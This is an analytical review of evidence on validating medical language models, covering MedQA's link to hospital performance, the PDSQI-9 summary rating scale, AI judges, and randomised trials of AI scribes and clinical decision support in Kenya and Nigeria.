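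To assess criterion validity, Alaa and colleagues compare α, a model's accuracy on hospital patients matched to exam questions it answered correctly, with its overall hospital accuracy. α is only about 9 percentage points higher on average, and they conclude that a correct exam answer does not strongly predict a correct clinical decision. However, overall accuracy already includes those matched patients, which shrinks the difference. Hospital accuracy is about 22 points higher on average when the model answered the matched exam question correctly than when it answered wrongly, with the difference ranging from 3 points for GPT-4 to 36 for PMY MedLlama. For most of the models, then, exam answers do help predict which patients they will get right.

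Alaa and colleagues also write that α should approach 1 if criterion validity is perfect. But α cannot approach 1 for a model that does much worse in the hospital than on the exam. PMY MedLlama got 36% of hospital cases and 75% of exam questions right, so its α could not have exceeded 36/75, or 48%. Its actual α was 45%.

The exam is much less informative about which model is best. Across the seven models in Alaa and colleagues' table, the correlation between exam and hospital performance is −0.06, though they describe it as modest. They also write that GPT-4 leads on MedQA, but PMY MedLlama has the highest score in the table. The table still supports their wider point about rankings, since Llama 3 was sixth on the exam and first in the hospital.

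Seven models are too few to establish whether the correlation is positive or negative. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.78 to 0.72. The correlation would be 0.18 without GPT-4 and −0.68 without Orpomed. Several of the models appear from their names to derive from Llama, so the seven are not independent cases.

GPT-4's result is also hard to interpret because, as Alaa and colleagues report, it often gave no answer to the hospital cases. If it had declined 40% of them, for example, and each refusal counted as an error, its score of 28% would mean it got 47% of the cases it answered right. A hospital would want to know about the refusals, but they are not evidence that the model lacks medical knowledge.

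The matching rule also weakens the comparison. An exam question might ask which drug to give first for newly diagnosed diabetes, with metformin as the answer. A matched note might describe someone who has taken metformin for ten years and is in hospital with a broken hip. The two share an answer but require different knowledge. In the hospital case, the "right" answer is also whatever the doctor chose, even if another drug would have been as good. Alaa and colleagues acknowledge that matching on the correct answer may be a poor measure of clinical similarity and suggest that clinicians help to define a better one.

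Part of the fall in accuracy must come from the format. A model that knows half the answers on a four-option exam and guesses the rest scores 62.5%, but guessing helps very little with a patient's note. In line with this, all the models did worse on MedQA when Alaa and colleagues added more answer choices.

### Coverage and rankings

To assess content validity, Alaa and colleagues used software to extract medical concepts from the exam questions and the notes, and sorted both into 15 clinical scenarios, such as diagnosis or managing treatment. Compared with the notes, MedQA had proportionately more about diagnosis and less about treatment. The notes also contained far more concepts than the exam vignettes, which their writers deliberately keep short.

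The shortage of treatment questions is a clearer sign of a gap in coverage than the number of concepts in each text. The number of concepts measures how cluttered a text is, and a benchmark of short questions could still cover every common disease. A more direct test of coverage would list the diagnoses a hospital sees most often and count how many appear in at least one question. Irrelevant details also matter because they easily distract language models, and a benchmark can only test for this weakness if its cases contain them.

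To test construct validity, Alaa and colleagues compared the models' rankings on the exam with their rankings in the hospital. These rankings come from the same table as the criterion result, so they don't provide independent support for it. The study also didn't include a discriminant test. If MedQA scores predicted skill at summarising notes as well as they predicted skill at diagnosis, the scores would probably reflect general ability more than medical knowledge.

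### Newer tests of the same question

All seven models are now old. *Knowledge-Practice Performance Gap in Clinical Large Language Models* cites a MedQA score of 96% for OpenAI's o1-preview, which is no longer recent either. *Medmarks* (2026), a collection of 30 open benchmarks, describes an older suite of medical question sets as mostly saturated, meaning that leading models have largely mastered it. A hospital can't use an exam to choose between models that all score about 96%, whatever the exam measures.

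*An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) shows that exam-style knowledge and the ability to use it can diverge widely in newer tests. Ten models scored between 0.975 and 0.997 on questions about clinical guidelines, but only between 0.182 and 0.447 on real laboratory scenarios, and their rankings changed from one level of the benchmark to another. On the real scenarios, they were fairly good at identifying the relevant clinical information (0.770 on average) but poor at matching it to evidence (0.165) and making recommendations (0.160). The automated grader that produced these scores generally agreed well with three physicians, but less well on the use of evidence, so there is more doubt about the size of that gap than about whether it exists.

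In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested whether MedQA predicts how well people do with a model's help. They gave 1,298 people in the UK ten medical scenarios and required most of them to consult one of three language models. They also tested the models on 236 MedQA questions about the conditions in the scenarios. The models' accuracy on these questions was largely uncorrelated with how well their users did. In several cases, a model scored over 80% on the questions while its users succeeded less than 20% of the time.

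With roughly 24 questions per scenario, each exam score could easily be off by 15 points, which would weaken any correlation. More importantly, the models did have the knowledge. Given the full scenario directly, they named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases, whereas people using them did so in fewer than 34.5%. Users often left out symptoms or didn't adopt a correct suggestion. The result is therefore compatible with MedQA being a valid test of knowledge, but it counts against inferring that a knowledgeable model will help the public.

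Exam results may not mean the same thing for a model as for a person. García-Hidalgo, Carpio-Salmerón and colleagues (2026), in *Construct Validity of Frontier Large Language Models*, tested 12 configurations of GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 on the Spanish exams for specialist training in medicine, nursing, psychology and pharmacy. The best configuration answered 94.8% of 839 questions correctly, and all 12 correctly answered 81% of the questions with complete data. Question difficulty for the models had a correlation of only 0.40 with difficulty for human candidates. In a simulation that treated the models as stronger candidates who found the same questions hard, the correlation was 0.63, even after allowing for scores near the ceiling.

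Researchers have studied how doctors' licensing scores relate to their later performance at work. García-Hidalgo and colleagues found that what makes a question hard for a person is only part of what makes it hard for a model, which is a good reason not to apply such evidence to models. They also found that always choosing the longest of the four options would score 34.6%, well above the 25% expected from guessing. They had no clear evidence that the models relied on such cues, but an exam that contains them could reward something other than knowledge.

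### A review of 445 benchmarks

Weak evidence of validity is also common in benchmarks outside medicine. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 language model benchmarks from leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, which they selected from 46,114 papers by keyword, automated screening and expert reading. Twenty-nine experts recorded what each benchmark was meant to measure, its tasks, its scoring, and the evidence for its claims.

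| Practice | Share of benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Defines what it measures | 78.2% |
| Offers some support for its construct validity | 53.4% |
| Compares results with a more realistic setting | 31.2% |
| Uses statistical tests or reports uncertainty | 16.0% |
| Uses complete real-world tasks | under 10% |

Of the definitions, 47.8% concerned concepts whose meaning is disputed. The 53.4% figure is generous because it includes papers that merely argued that their tasks were realistic. About 39% of benchmarks took at least some of their items from whatever data was easy to obtain. MedQA has a similar weakness because its questions were written to license doctors.

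Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations to developers:

1. Define the ability precisely and state what the definition excludes.
2. Measure only that ability. A test of diagnosis, for instance, shouldn't penalise a model for a formatting error.
3. Choose items that represent the whole task, preferably by random or stratified sampling.
4. Report the limitations of any reused data.
5. Check whether models may have seen the items in training, and keep some items private.
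6. Report uncertainty and use statistical tests to compare models.
7. Study the errors to find out whether they reflect the ability or something else.
8. Justify the link from the ability to the task, the scoring and the eventual claim.

The percentages are approximate. Two reviewers read 46 of the papers, and their average chance-corrected agreement was 0.52. The automated screen, a small OpenAI model, had an F1 of 84% on 50 test papers, and no one read the papers it rejected. The review also left out benchmarks published only in medical journals or by companies, so medical benchmarks in general may be better or worse than the ones it covered.

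A more serious limitation is that a developer could follow nearly all of this advice and still produce a benchmark that ranks models in the wrong order for a hospital. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2025), a checklist for medical benchmarks, addresses this more directly. A benchmark gets full marks on one item only if its developers provide evidence of how its scores relate to clinical performance, such as a small clinical validation, and half marks if they offer a theoretical discussion.

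### Whether to keep benchmarks at all

Some researchers would rather drop benchmarks than repair them. Alaa and colleagues discuss three such positions: that a fixed test becomes outdated as medicine changes, that evaluation should measure the effect on clinical decisions, and that conversational models should be tested in simulated conversations. They reply that benchmarks remain the easiest way to evaluate new models and reproduce results. Measuring clinical effects usually requires installing a model in a health system, which most researchers can't do, and a simulation is a constructed test that also needs validating.

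The reply is convincing about simulations. When Bean and colleagues replaced the people in their UK experiment with simulated users, the models scored better, and the results correlated only weakly with those of real users. The reply is less convincing about clinical effects, because a score can be convenient without being informative. Benchmarks can still help developers discard weak models early, as long as hospitals don't treat the surviving model's score as proof that it helps patients or clinicians, which requires a trial in clinical care.

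Alaa and colleagues propose that hospitals validate public benchmarks on their own records and publish only the results, so that no patient data leaves the hospital. Developers could then concentrate on the benchmarks that the most hospitals had validated. The idea is attractive, but each hospital would have to test many models. Even if the true correlation between benchmark scores and performance on a hospital's records were 0.50, a study would need about 16 models before the confidence interval around an estimate of that size excluded zero. By then the hospital would already know which model it preferred, so the benefit would go mainly to other hospitals and to anyone assessing the next model.

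### The PDSQI-9 rating scale

Unlike exam questions, summaries have no answer key, and BERTScore matches clinicians' judgements of their quality only loosely, so evaluators often ask doctors to rate them. *Development and Validation of the Provider Documentation Summarization Quality Instrument* (2025) describes one such rating scale, the PDSQI-9, developed by a team at the University of Wisconsin, the record software company Epic and other institutions. A doctor rates whether a summary is accurate, thorough, useful, organised, comprehensible and succinct, whether it cites its sources, whether it synthesises the facts, and whether it contains stigmatising language. The last item is a yes/no question, and the others are scored from 1 to 5, with a written description of each score.

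To establish content validity, a panel of nine people revised an older scale for doctors' notes over three rounds, adding items for problems they associated with language models. The panel included three physicians, software developers, data scientists and a quality improvement specialist, but no patients or nurses. This mix is reasonable for evaluating summaries that doctors read before an appointment, but less so for letters to patients.

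The scale measures accuracy against the doctor's notes, so it doesn't count an error when a summary repeats a mistake in them. A score of 5 means that every statement can be traced to the notes. This is a sensible standard for summarising software, but a summary that meets it can still be wrong about the patient.

The team tested the scale on summaries for 200 patients, each based on notes from three to five earlier visits. GPT-4o wrote 100 summaries, and two smaller models, Mixtral 8x7B and Llama 3 8B, wrote 50 each. Seven physicians completed 779 ratings, which took about ten minutes each.

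The headline reliability is an intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) of 0.867. The ICC estimates how much of the variation in scores reflects differences between summaries, as opposed to disagreement between raters. The version used here describes the average of several raters. For five, the number given with the team's reliability results, the reliability of a single physician would be:

0.867 / (5 − 4 × 0.867) = 0.57

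This is close to the team's reported Krippendorff's α of 0.575, which measures agreement between individual raters. The α was only 0.39 for accuracy and 0.15 for comprehensibility, the latter partly because nearly all the summaries were easy to understand. A hospital that has one doctor rate each summary should expect the lower figures.

The team also reports a Cronbach's α of 0.879 as evidence that the items measure one underlying quality. But this figure can't describe consistency between the eight graded items, because the largest eigenvalue of their correlation matrix is 2.648, which limits their α to about 0.71. The 0.879 probably measures agreement between raters again, because the team gives a separate value for each item, and consistency between items can't be calculated from a single item.

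Factor analysis, which looks for groups of items that rise and fall together, is more useful. Four factors explained 58% of the variation. The first combined citations, organisation, succinctness and, more weakly, usefulness. Comprehensibility and accuracy each formed a factor almost alone, and thoroughness dominated the fourth. The synthesis item didn't fit well anywhere. The team presents this as support for the scale's structure, although a factor with one item is little evidence of a broader dimension. The analysis does show that accuracy was nearly unrelated to organisation. A tidy, well-cited summary containing a false statement could therefore have a high average score across all the items, so evaluators should report accuracy separately.

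Physicians gave higher scores to GPT-4o summaries written with error-free instructions than to summaries from the two weaker models, which were told to make mistakes. The team calls this a test of discriminant validity. It is a known-groups test, and an easy one, because the groups differed in both the model and the instructions. It shows that the scale can separate good summaries from deliberately bad ones, but a hospital choosing between two strong products needs much finer distinctions. Summaries of longer notes also received lower ratings for thoroughness (a correlation of −0.31), as one would expect if long records are harder to summarise.

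This evidence is also specific to the original wording and setting. *Artificial Intelligence-Generated Electronic Medical Record Summarization in Breast Surgical Oncology* describes a pilot that used a modified PDSQI-9. Modifying an instrument can change what its scores mean and how well raters agree.

### Language models as judges

Spending ten minutes of a doctor's time on each summary is impractical for a developer who wants to test every new version. *Automating Evaluation of AI Text Generation in Healthcare* (Croxford, Gao and colleagues, 2025) tested language models as judges, using the same notes, summaries and rubric that physicians had used. On 40 of the 200 summaries, held back for testing, it compared the median score from seven physicians with the median from seven runs of each model. The best judge, OpenAI's o3-mini with five worked examples in its instructions, reached an intraclass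 correlation coefficient (ICC) of 0.818, taking 22 seconds and costing about 5 cents per summary. On a second task, summarising patients' active problems, its ICC was 0.710.

The 0.818 is again the reliability of an average, here of the physicians' median score and the judge's score. The corresponding figure for agreement between the two is 0.818 / (2 − 0.818), or 0.69. This type of ICC also ignores constant differences, so a judge that gave every summary exactly one point more than the physicians did would get a perfect 1. This matters because o3-mini typically matched the physicians' score or exceeded it by a point.

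The result also appears to pool all the items. Its confidence interval, 0.772 to 0.854, has the width expected for about 320 pairs of scores, or eight per summary. Pooling gives a judge credit for matching the usual differences in scores between items. A judge that ignored the text and always gave 5 for comprehensibility and 3 for organisation would partly agree with the doctors, because those were the doctors' typical scores.

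Croxford and colleagues also replaced one physician at a time with the AI judge and found no significant change in the group's ICC. This is a weak test, because one rater among seven has little effect on the ICC. If the seven physicians were equally reliable, replacing one with a judge that agreed with the rest only half as well would lower the ICC from about 0.87 to 0.83.

Agreement between automated scores and expert ratings on one task is a poor guide to agreement on another. In *Challenges in AI Based Tumor Board Case Summarization and Recommendations*, Yim, Damm and colleagues (2026) studied text for meetings where cancer specialists discuss patients. AI judges' scores correlated about 0.6 with experts' ratings of treatment recommendations, but for case summaries, automatic measures correlated only about 0.2 with experts' ratings. *Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2026)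 reports that scores on some medical benchmarks are highly sensitive to which model does the grading, so changing the judge can raise a system's score even when the system has not improved.

### Errors that doctors and judges share

Agreement with physicians is criterion evidence, so its value depends on the quality of the physicians' ratings. Taking the median of seven ratings removes many individual mistakes, but not those that most of the raters make. Physicians and AI judges may both overlook a fact that the summary left out, especially when the record is long, and both may trust fluent writing.

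Suppose that 20 of 100 summaries omit something serious, such as an allergy. The doctors flag 12 of these omissions and the AI judge flags 11, and neither raises any false alarms.

| | Judge flags it | Judge does not flag it |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors flag it | 10 | 2 |
| Doctors do not flag it | 1 | 87 |

In the invented example, the judge and the doctors agree on 97 summaries, and kappa is 0.85. *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge*, a study of answers to patients' questions about surgery, reports almost the same kappa, 0.852, between its judge and physicians. The judge in the invented example finds 83% of the omissions that the doctors noticed but only 55% of all omissions. Seven of the 87 summaries that neither the judge nor the doctors flagged lack a serious fact, and comparing their ratings could not reveal this. The psychologist's check of the judge model in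 the Veterans Affairs study had the same limit.

AI judges also have faults that doctors don't share, and pooled agreement can make these hard to see too. Pakull, Warmer and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-paradigm audit of large language model judges for clinical text evaluation*, tested six open-weight models on German hospital texts that experts had already rated. On rating scales, the judges' overall agreement with the experts was often high, but replacing the experts with a well-performing judge changed 57.2% of individual ratings. Some of those changes are ordinary disagreement, since a single expert would often differ from the panel as well. The direction of the changes is more worrying, because in summaries of medical reports the judge mostly rated accuracy and succinctness too high and thoroughness too low.

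In head-to-head comparisons of discharge summaries, the AI judge chose a different winner from the experts in 41.7% of cases. The experts preferred the summary written by a person 84.6% of the time, compared with 66.3% for the judge. All six judges leaned towards machine-written text, including those that had not written any of it. When Pakull and colleagues swapped the order of the two summaries, the judges reversed between 17% and 34% of their choices.

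A constant bias does little harm when a developer compares two versions of the same software, because it affects both scores equally, but it can mislead a hospital that is deciding whether software writes better summaries than its doctors. AI judges can also miss errors. The most sensitive judge missed 10% of the major and critical errors that experts had marked in letters to patients, but it raised many false alarms. The least sensitive missed 87%. Pakull and colleagues studied only models that a hospital can run on its own computers, so stronger commercial models might do better.

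Researchers have tested BERTScore by planting errors in texts, and the same method can measure how often doctors and AI judges miss the same errors. The evaluator plants errors in summaries that several people have checked against the notes, then gives the altered summaries to both the doctors and the AI judge. Because the evaluator knows where each error is, an error that everyone overlooks still counts as a miss. The PDSQI-9 team came close to this design when it told models to make mistakes, but it scored the resulting summaries by physicians' ratings alone. Planted errors may be easier to spot than those a good model makes by itself, so the detection rates would probably be too high.

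## Pragmatic clinical testing

To find out whether doctors who read AI-written summaries treat patients better or finish work earlier, researchers have to put the software into clinical care and compare the results with care without it. An AI judge, even one that caught every planted error, would measure only the quality of the summaries.

### Pragmatic and explanatory trials

An explanatory trial tests whether an intervention can work under favourable conditions, while a pragmatic trial tests whether it does work under ordinary ones. Most trials fall somewhere in between. Trial designers can use PRECIS-2, a tool from 2015, to score a trial from 1 (very explanatory) to 5 (very pragmatic) in each of nine domains.

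In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) report a randomised trial of AI Consult, a program for primary care clinics in Kenya. The trial took place at Penda Health, a private network of clinics in and around Nairobi, where most patients see clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma instead of a medical degree. While a clinician types notes, the language model GPT-4o reads them and shows a coloured signal. Green means no concerns, yellow offers advice the clinician can choose to open, and red brings up a warning the clinician must acknowledge.

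| PRECIS-2 domain | A more explanatory choice | The Kenyan trial |
|---|---|---|
| Eligibility | Only patients with conditions the program handles well | Most patients, but not emergencies or routine check-ups |
| Recruitment | Advertising for volunteers | Research assistants invited patients at the clinic and obtained written consent |
| Setting | A teaching hospital | 16 working clinics, all in one network |
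| Organisation | Extra staff to run the program | Existing staff and record system |
| Flexibility of delivery | A fixed procedure for every warning | Clinicians could accept, change or disregard advice |
| Flexibility of adherence | Researchers press clinicians to comply | No incentives or enforcement |
| Follow-up | Repeated examinations | Phone calls on days 3 and 14 |
| Primary outcome | Errors that the program detects | Treatment failure within 14 days |
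| Primary analysis | Only clinicians who used the program | Patients counted by their clinician's assigned arm, leaving out those who saw several clinicians |

The trial was pragmatic in most domains, though less so in recruitment and follow-up, because clinics don't normally ask for written consent or phone every patient twice.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study of nearly 40,000 visits to the same network, was more explanatory about adherence, because managers coached clinicians who ignored red warnings and told them how they ranked against colleagues. Its results therefore reflect both the program and the management campaign. A clinic that installs only the program should expect results closer to those of the later trial. However, a disappointing result is harder to explain with the pragmatic design, since the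 program may have given bad advice or clinicians may not have followed good advice.

### What each design can establish

In silent running, the software processes live notes but staff don't see its output. This shows whether it can process half-finished notes, how many alerts it would produce, and how many would be right, but not what staff would do about them.

Korom and colleagues also ran the program silently for clinicians without access, logging the warnings they would have received. This allowed a comparison between the two groups of the share of visits in which the program's last rating was still red. After a month, this share was only slightly lower among clinicians who saw the warnings, so most of them evidently weren't acting on them. It fell substantially once the coaching began. However, the same model raised each warning and assessed whether the problem had gone, using only the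 note, so a clinician could turn red to yellow by writing more without treating the patient differently.

A before-and-after study compares the same hospital or staff before and after the software arrives. It is cheap, but it can't separate the software's effect from other changes. *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout* evaluated scribes, programs that listen to a consultation and draft the note. The share of clinicians reporting burnout fell from 51.9% to 38.8% in 30 days. If clinicians tend to volunteer when they are most exhausted, some would have felt better a month later even without the scribe.

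A comparison group controls for changes that affect everyone. *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice* describes a study of 8,581 clinicians by Rotenstein and colleagues, which compared changes among the 1,809 who adopted scribes with changes among those who didn't. Adopters spent 16 fewer minutes on documentation per eight scheduled hours. Clinicians who choose to adopt a scribe may still differ from those who don't. For instance, they may already have been trying to shorten their notes.

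A stepped rollout gives everyone the software in stages, ideally in random order. At each stage, researchers compare staff who have it with staff who are still waiting. This suits a hospital that can't train everyone at once, but the comparison ends when the last group gets access.

Full randomisation keeps a comparison group throughout. For software that advises clinicians, researchers usually randomise clinicians rather than patients, because a clinician who has learned from a warning may apply that lesson to patients in the control arm. Korom and colleagues found evidence of such learning: among clinicians with the program, the share of visits that triggered a red warning fell from 45% to 35%. Randomising clinicians requires more patients, since patients of the same clinician tend to have similar results, and Agweyu and colleagues allowed for 1.5 times as many.

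### A hospital screener for opioid misuse

Afshar, Resnik and colleagues (2024), in *Outcomes and Cost-Effectiveness of an EHR-Embedded AI Screener for Identifying Hospitalized Adults*, report a before-and-after study of a program that reads hospital notes for signs of opioid misuse. The program converts the notes into standard medical concepts and passes them to a neural network, which the team had trained on patients' scores on a drug abuse questionnaire. If the estimated probability of misuse exceeds 5%, an alert appears when staff open the patient's chart. The alert recommends a consultation with the addiction team and includes an option to order an assessment of withdrawal symptoms.

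The University of Wisconsin's hospital used the screener from March to October 2023. The team compared hospitalisations in those months with those in the same months of 2021 and 2022, 51,760 in total.

| Outcome | Before | After | Adjusted odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had an addiction consultation | 1.35% | 1.51% | 1.09 (0.93–1.28) |
| Received medication for opioid use disorder | 0.76% | 0.71% | 0.87 (0.69–1.09) |
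| Readmitted within 30 days, consulted patients | 13.7% | 7.9% | 0.53 (0.30–0.91) |
| Readmitted within 30 days, all patients | 13.9% | 14.0% | 1.00 (0.94–1.07) |

The primary result was that consultations were "non-inferior" with the screener, meaning that their rate had not fallen by more than 0.5 percentage points. This is a weak test because the hospital added the alerts to its existing practice and doctors could still request consultations themselves. If every doctor had ignored the alerts, the rate would probably have stayed about the same and the screener would have passed.

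The fall in readmissions among consulted patients is more striking. The unchanged rate for all patients doesn't contradict it, because the estimated 16 readmissions avoided would be less than 0.1% of about 17,600 hospitalisations. But the screener is unlikely to have caused most of the fall. Only 34 of the 267 consultations after its introduction came through an alert. At the earlier readmission rate of 13.7%, those 34 consultations could have prevented about five readmissions at most. Even if none of the 34 patients had been readmitted, the rate among the other 233 would have been 9.0%, still well below the earlier rate.

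The alerts may have reminded doctors to request consultations in the usual way. If so, they prompted few extra consultations, since the overall rate barely rose. They also can't have prompted every consultation, because alerts appeared in only 157 hospitalisations, so at least 110 consulted patients had no alert.

Treatment doesn't explain the fall in readmissions either. The published counts imply that the share of consulted patients who received medication dropped from 57% to 47%. Alcohol misuse and liver disease also became less common among consulted patients. It therefore seems more likely that the addiction team was seeing patients with milder problems. Afshar and colleagues adjusted for age, insurance and general ill health, among other things, but not for the severity of addiction.

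The study has since appeared in *Nature Medicine*. A press release from the UW School of Medicine and Public Health, *AI screening tool helps refer patients for opioid use disorder treatment*, says that patients whom the AI identified had 47% lower odds of readmission than patients whom doctors referred. The 2024 version of the study instead compared two periods, and most patients who received a consultation in the later period did not come through an alert. The release also reports savings of $108,800, but this is about 16 times $6,801, the estimated cost of avoiding one readmission, so it appears to be what the hospital spent rather than what it saved.

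### Randomised trials of AI scribes

Two trials published in *NEJM AI* in 2025 give better evidence, though mainly about clinicians. In *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice*, Lukac, Turner and colleagues (2025) randomised 238 physicians in Los Angeles to one of two scribes (Microsoft's DAX Copilot or Nabla) or to their usual practice for two months. The primary outcome was time spent writing notes, as recorded in computer logs.

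| Compared with usual practice | DAX Copilot | Nabla |
|---|---|---|
| Share of visits in which physicians used the scribe | 33.5% | 29.5% |
| Change in time writing notes (95% interval) | −1.7% (−9.4 to +5.9) | −9.5% (−17.2 to −1.8) |
| Change in task load, scale of 0 to 400 | −39.9 | −31.7 |
| Change in work exhaustion, scale of 0 to 4 | −0.32 | −0.23 |

The 9.5% saving for Nabla is an average over all visits, including the 70% in which physicians didn't use it. If the whole saving came from the visits in which they did, and those visits were otherwise typical, the saving per use was about 32% (9.5/0.295). An explanatory trial that required constant use might have reported a figure near 32%. The 9.5% figure is more useful to a hospital deciding whether to buy licences for physicians who can choose when to use the tool.

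DAX Copilot did not clearly save time, yet its users' ratings of workload and exhaustion improved at least as much. Writing may have become less tiring without becoming faster. Alternatively, physicians who knew they had a new tool may have answered the survey more favorably. Physicians inevitably know whether they have a scribe, so the trial can't distinguish these explanations.

In the pilot study *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting*, most physicians reported saving hours a week on records outside clinic hours, but the average saving on notes recorded in logs was 13.6 minutes a day, or a little over an hour in a five-day week. The two figures don't cover quite the same people or work, but the gap is large and gives a reason for caution about self-reports.

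The other trial was a stepped rollout at Wisconsin's clinics. According to Rethinking Clinical Trials' *Grand Rounds January 30, 2026* (2026), 66 practitioners got access to a scribe in week 1, 7 or 13 of a 24-week study, with the start week assigned at random. Consultant360's *Ambient AI Scribes Linked to Lower Work Exhaustion in Multistate Pragmatic Trial* reports that burnout fell by 0.44 points on a five-point scale (95% interval 0.25 to 0.62) and time on notes fell by 0.36 hours a day. Professional fulfilment, the other primary outcome, rose by 0.14 points, too little to count as a meaningful improvement.

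In their talk *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence*, Afshar and Baumann (2026) report that practitioners used the scribe for a median of 71% of notes, more than twice the share in Los Angeles. This may be partly because practitioners could join only if they were willing to use the scribe and had completed training. Afshar and Baumann also report that the scribe appeared to reduce work outside working hours by half an hour a day, but that without the most extreme 3% of observations the reduction was 0.19 hours and no longer significant.

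The summary by Rethinking Clinical Trials describes the effects as sustained throughout the trial. But all 66 practitioners had the scribe from week 13, so there was no comparison group for the last 12 weeks.

Pooled results are less certain than either trial suggests. *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI*, a meta-analysis, calculated the range of effects on burnout that might occur in a new setting, and that range included the possibility of no effect.

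Neither trial tested whether patients got healthier. Physicians in Los Angeles reported that clinically significant inaccuracies occurred "occasionally". In Wisconsin, the AI-assisted notes averaged 4.44 out of 5 for accuracy on the PDSQI-9, which is hard to interpret without scores for notes that practitioners wrote unaided. The Wisconsin team did compare the two kinds of notes on billing codes, where AI-assisted notes scored 6.87 out of 10 and unaided notes scored 5.94.

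### Better notes without clearly better outcomes

The Kenyan trial of AI Consult randomised 103 clinical officers and followed patients for treatment failure, defined as returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned higher-level care, or suffering a safety event such as a missed diagnosis or death. Among the 9,347 patients analysed, treatment failure occurred in 2.2% of the AI arm and 2.0% of the control arm.

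Slightly more patients in the AI arm had a treatment failure, but after adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds ratio was 0.77 in favour of the program (95% interval 0.55 to 1.08). The direction probably reversed because clinics contributed different shares of patients to the two arms. One clinic supplied 23% of patients in the AI arm but 9% in the control arm. Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes the result as a non-significant 23% decrease in treatment failures, but the decrease appears only in the adjusted odds.

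Agweyu and colleagues conclude that any benefit is probably modest. Their interval runs from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more. They had planned the trial to detect a halving of failures, from 2% to 1%. If the true odds ratio were 0.77, a trial with the same assumptions would need roughly 40,000 patients. A 14-day follow-up would also miss some benefits. A clinical officer told Michigan Public about an infant whose heart defect was found because the program flagged a fast heart rate. If the officer had sent the child home, the mistake might not have become apparent within two weeks.

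The clearest improvements were in the notes. Physicians who reviewed 2,000 consultations rated diagnoses, treatment plans and completeness higher in the AI arm, with odds ratios of about 1.7. But clinicians could copy the program's suggestions into the record, so the reviewers may partly have been rating GPT-4o's writing. Correct antibiotic use and treatment for high blood pressure did not differ significantly between the arms.

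*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) directly tested whether better notes mean better care at two clinics in Nigeria. Community health workers examined patients, wrote a care plan for each, and revised it after reading a language model's comments. A physician then independently examined and treated the same patients, and judged both versions of each plan without being told which was which. Academic physicians judged the plans for 59 of the patients from the written notes.

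| Who judged the plans | Patients | Unassisted plans with any error | Change with assistance, in points (approximate 95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians who had examined the patients | 450 | 64% | −1 (−4 to +2) |
| The same physicians, for the 59 patients | 59 | 93% | −4 (−13 to +6) |
| Academic physicians, from notes | 59 | 63% | −16 (−24 to −7) |

For the same 59 patients, the physicians who worked from notes found a much larger improvement. The intervals overlap, and the team had chosen these patients because their plans were especially poor or had changed a lot, so the size of the gap is uncertain. The academic physicians may have been right. They had more training, and the disagreement seemed to centre on patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure, for whom extra treatment brings benefits years later.

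Laboratory tests provide evidence that doesn't depend on either group's judgement. After the model's comments, health workers ordered anaemia tests for 14.5% of patients instead of 9.1%, but the share of all patients who had anaemia and weren't tested barely changed, from 10.0% to 9.8%. The extra tests went almost entirely to people without anaemia. The health workers nevertheless reported that the model had improved care in 95% of cases.

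### How validity and benefit come apart

A correct alert helps a patient only if several other things happen. In this invented example, 100 patients in a hospital have an untreated condition. The software flags 80% of them, staff see 80% of the alerts in time, act on 25% of those, and start treatment for half of the patients concerned, and treatment prevents a bad outcome in 20%. The number who benefit is:

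100 × 0.80 × 0.80 × 0.25 × 0.50 × 0.20 = 1.6

If developers raise recall from 80% to 95%, the number rises from 1.6 to 1.9. If staff act on half of the alerts instead of a quarter, the number doubles to 3.2. Net benefit doesn't include later steps, such as whether staff act on an alert.

In the UK experiment by Bean, Payne and colleagues, the language models did far better alone than the members of the public who consulted them, and those people did no better than a control group without the models. The trial was explanatory by the standards of PRECIS-2, because the illnesses were invented and nobody's care depended on the answers. People who are really ill might describe their symptoms more fully, or less clearly.

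A system can also improve care without measuring what it is meant to measure. Suppose a hospital installs a depression screener that flags patients almost at random. The alerts prompt nurses to start asking every patient about mood, and treatment improves. A trial would correctly show a benefit, but a poster reminding nurses to ask about mood might have worked as well, so it would be wrong to conclude that the screener can identify depression.

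An outcome alone can't separate these explanations. Process data, meaning records of what happened between the software's output and the outcome, often can.

| Explanation | Process data that would support it |
|---|---|
| Staff didn't see the alert in time | Alerts that fire after the decision, or for charts that nobody opens |
| Staff saw it and did nothing | Many dismissals and few orders |
| Staff acted, but no treatment followed | More consultations without more prescriptions |
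| The advice was wrong | Errors in an audit of flagged and unflagged cases |
| The software raised attention generally | Similar improvement in patients whom it never flagged |
| The patients had changed | Milder illness among treated patients after the launch |

At the Wisconsin hospital, the screener produced 4,328 alerts, a median of ten for each flagged hospitalisation. Staff dismissed 3,789 of them (88%), nearly always without giving a reason. (Afshar and colleagues report that 90.6% of alerts were dismissed without a reason, but this matches their other figures only as a share of dismissals.) The team had expected about 3% of inpatients, or some 530 in those months, to have opioid use disorder, but alerts appeared for only 157. The dismissals and the shortfall suggest that the problem lay at least partly in how the alerts reached staff and what staff did with them. An inexpensive further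 check would be to run the screener on the stored notes from 2021 and 2022, then compare consultation rates for patients it flagged in 2023 with those for patients it would have flagged earlier.

In Kenya, expert reviewers judged 92% of 1,000 red warnings to be mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, but clinicians fully followed only 19.5% and partly followed 57.3%. This suggests the program would do more good if clinicians took more of its advice. The audit covered only red warnings, though, so it can't measure how many serious problems the program missed.

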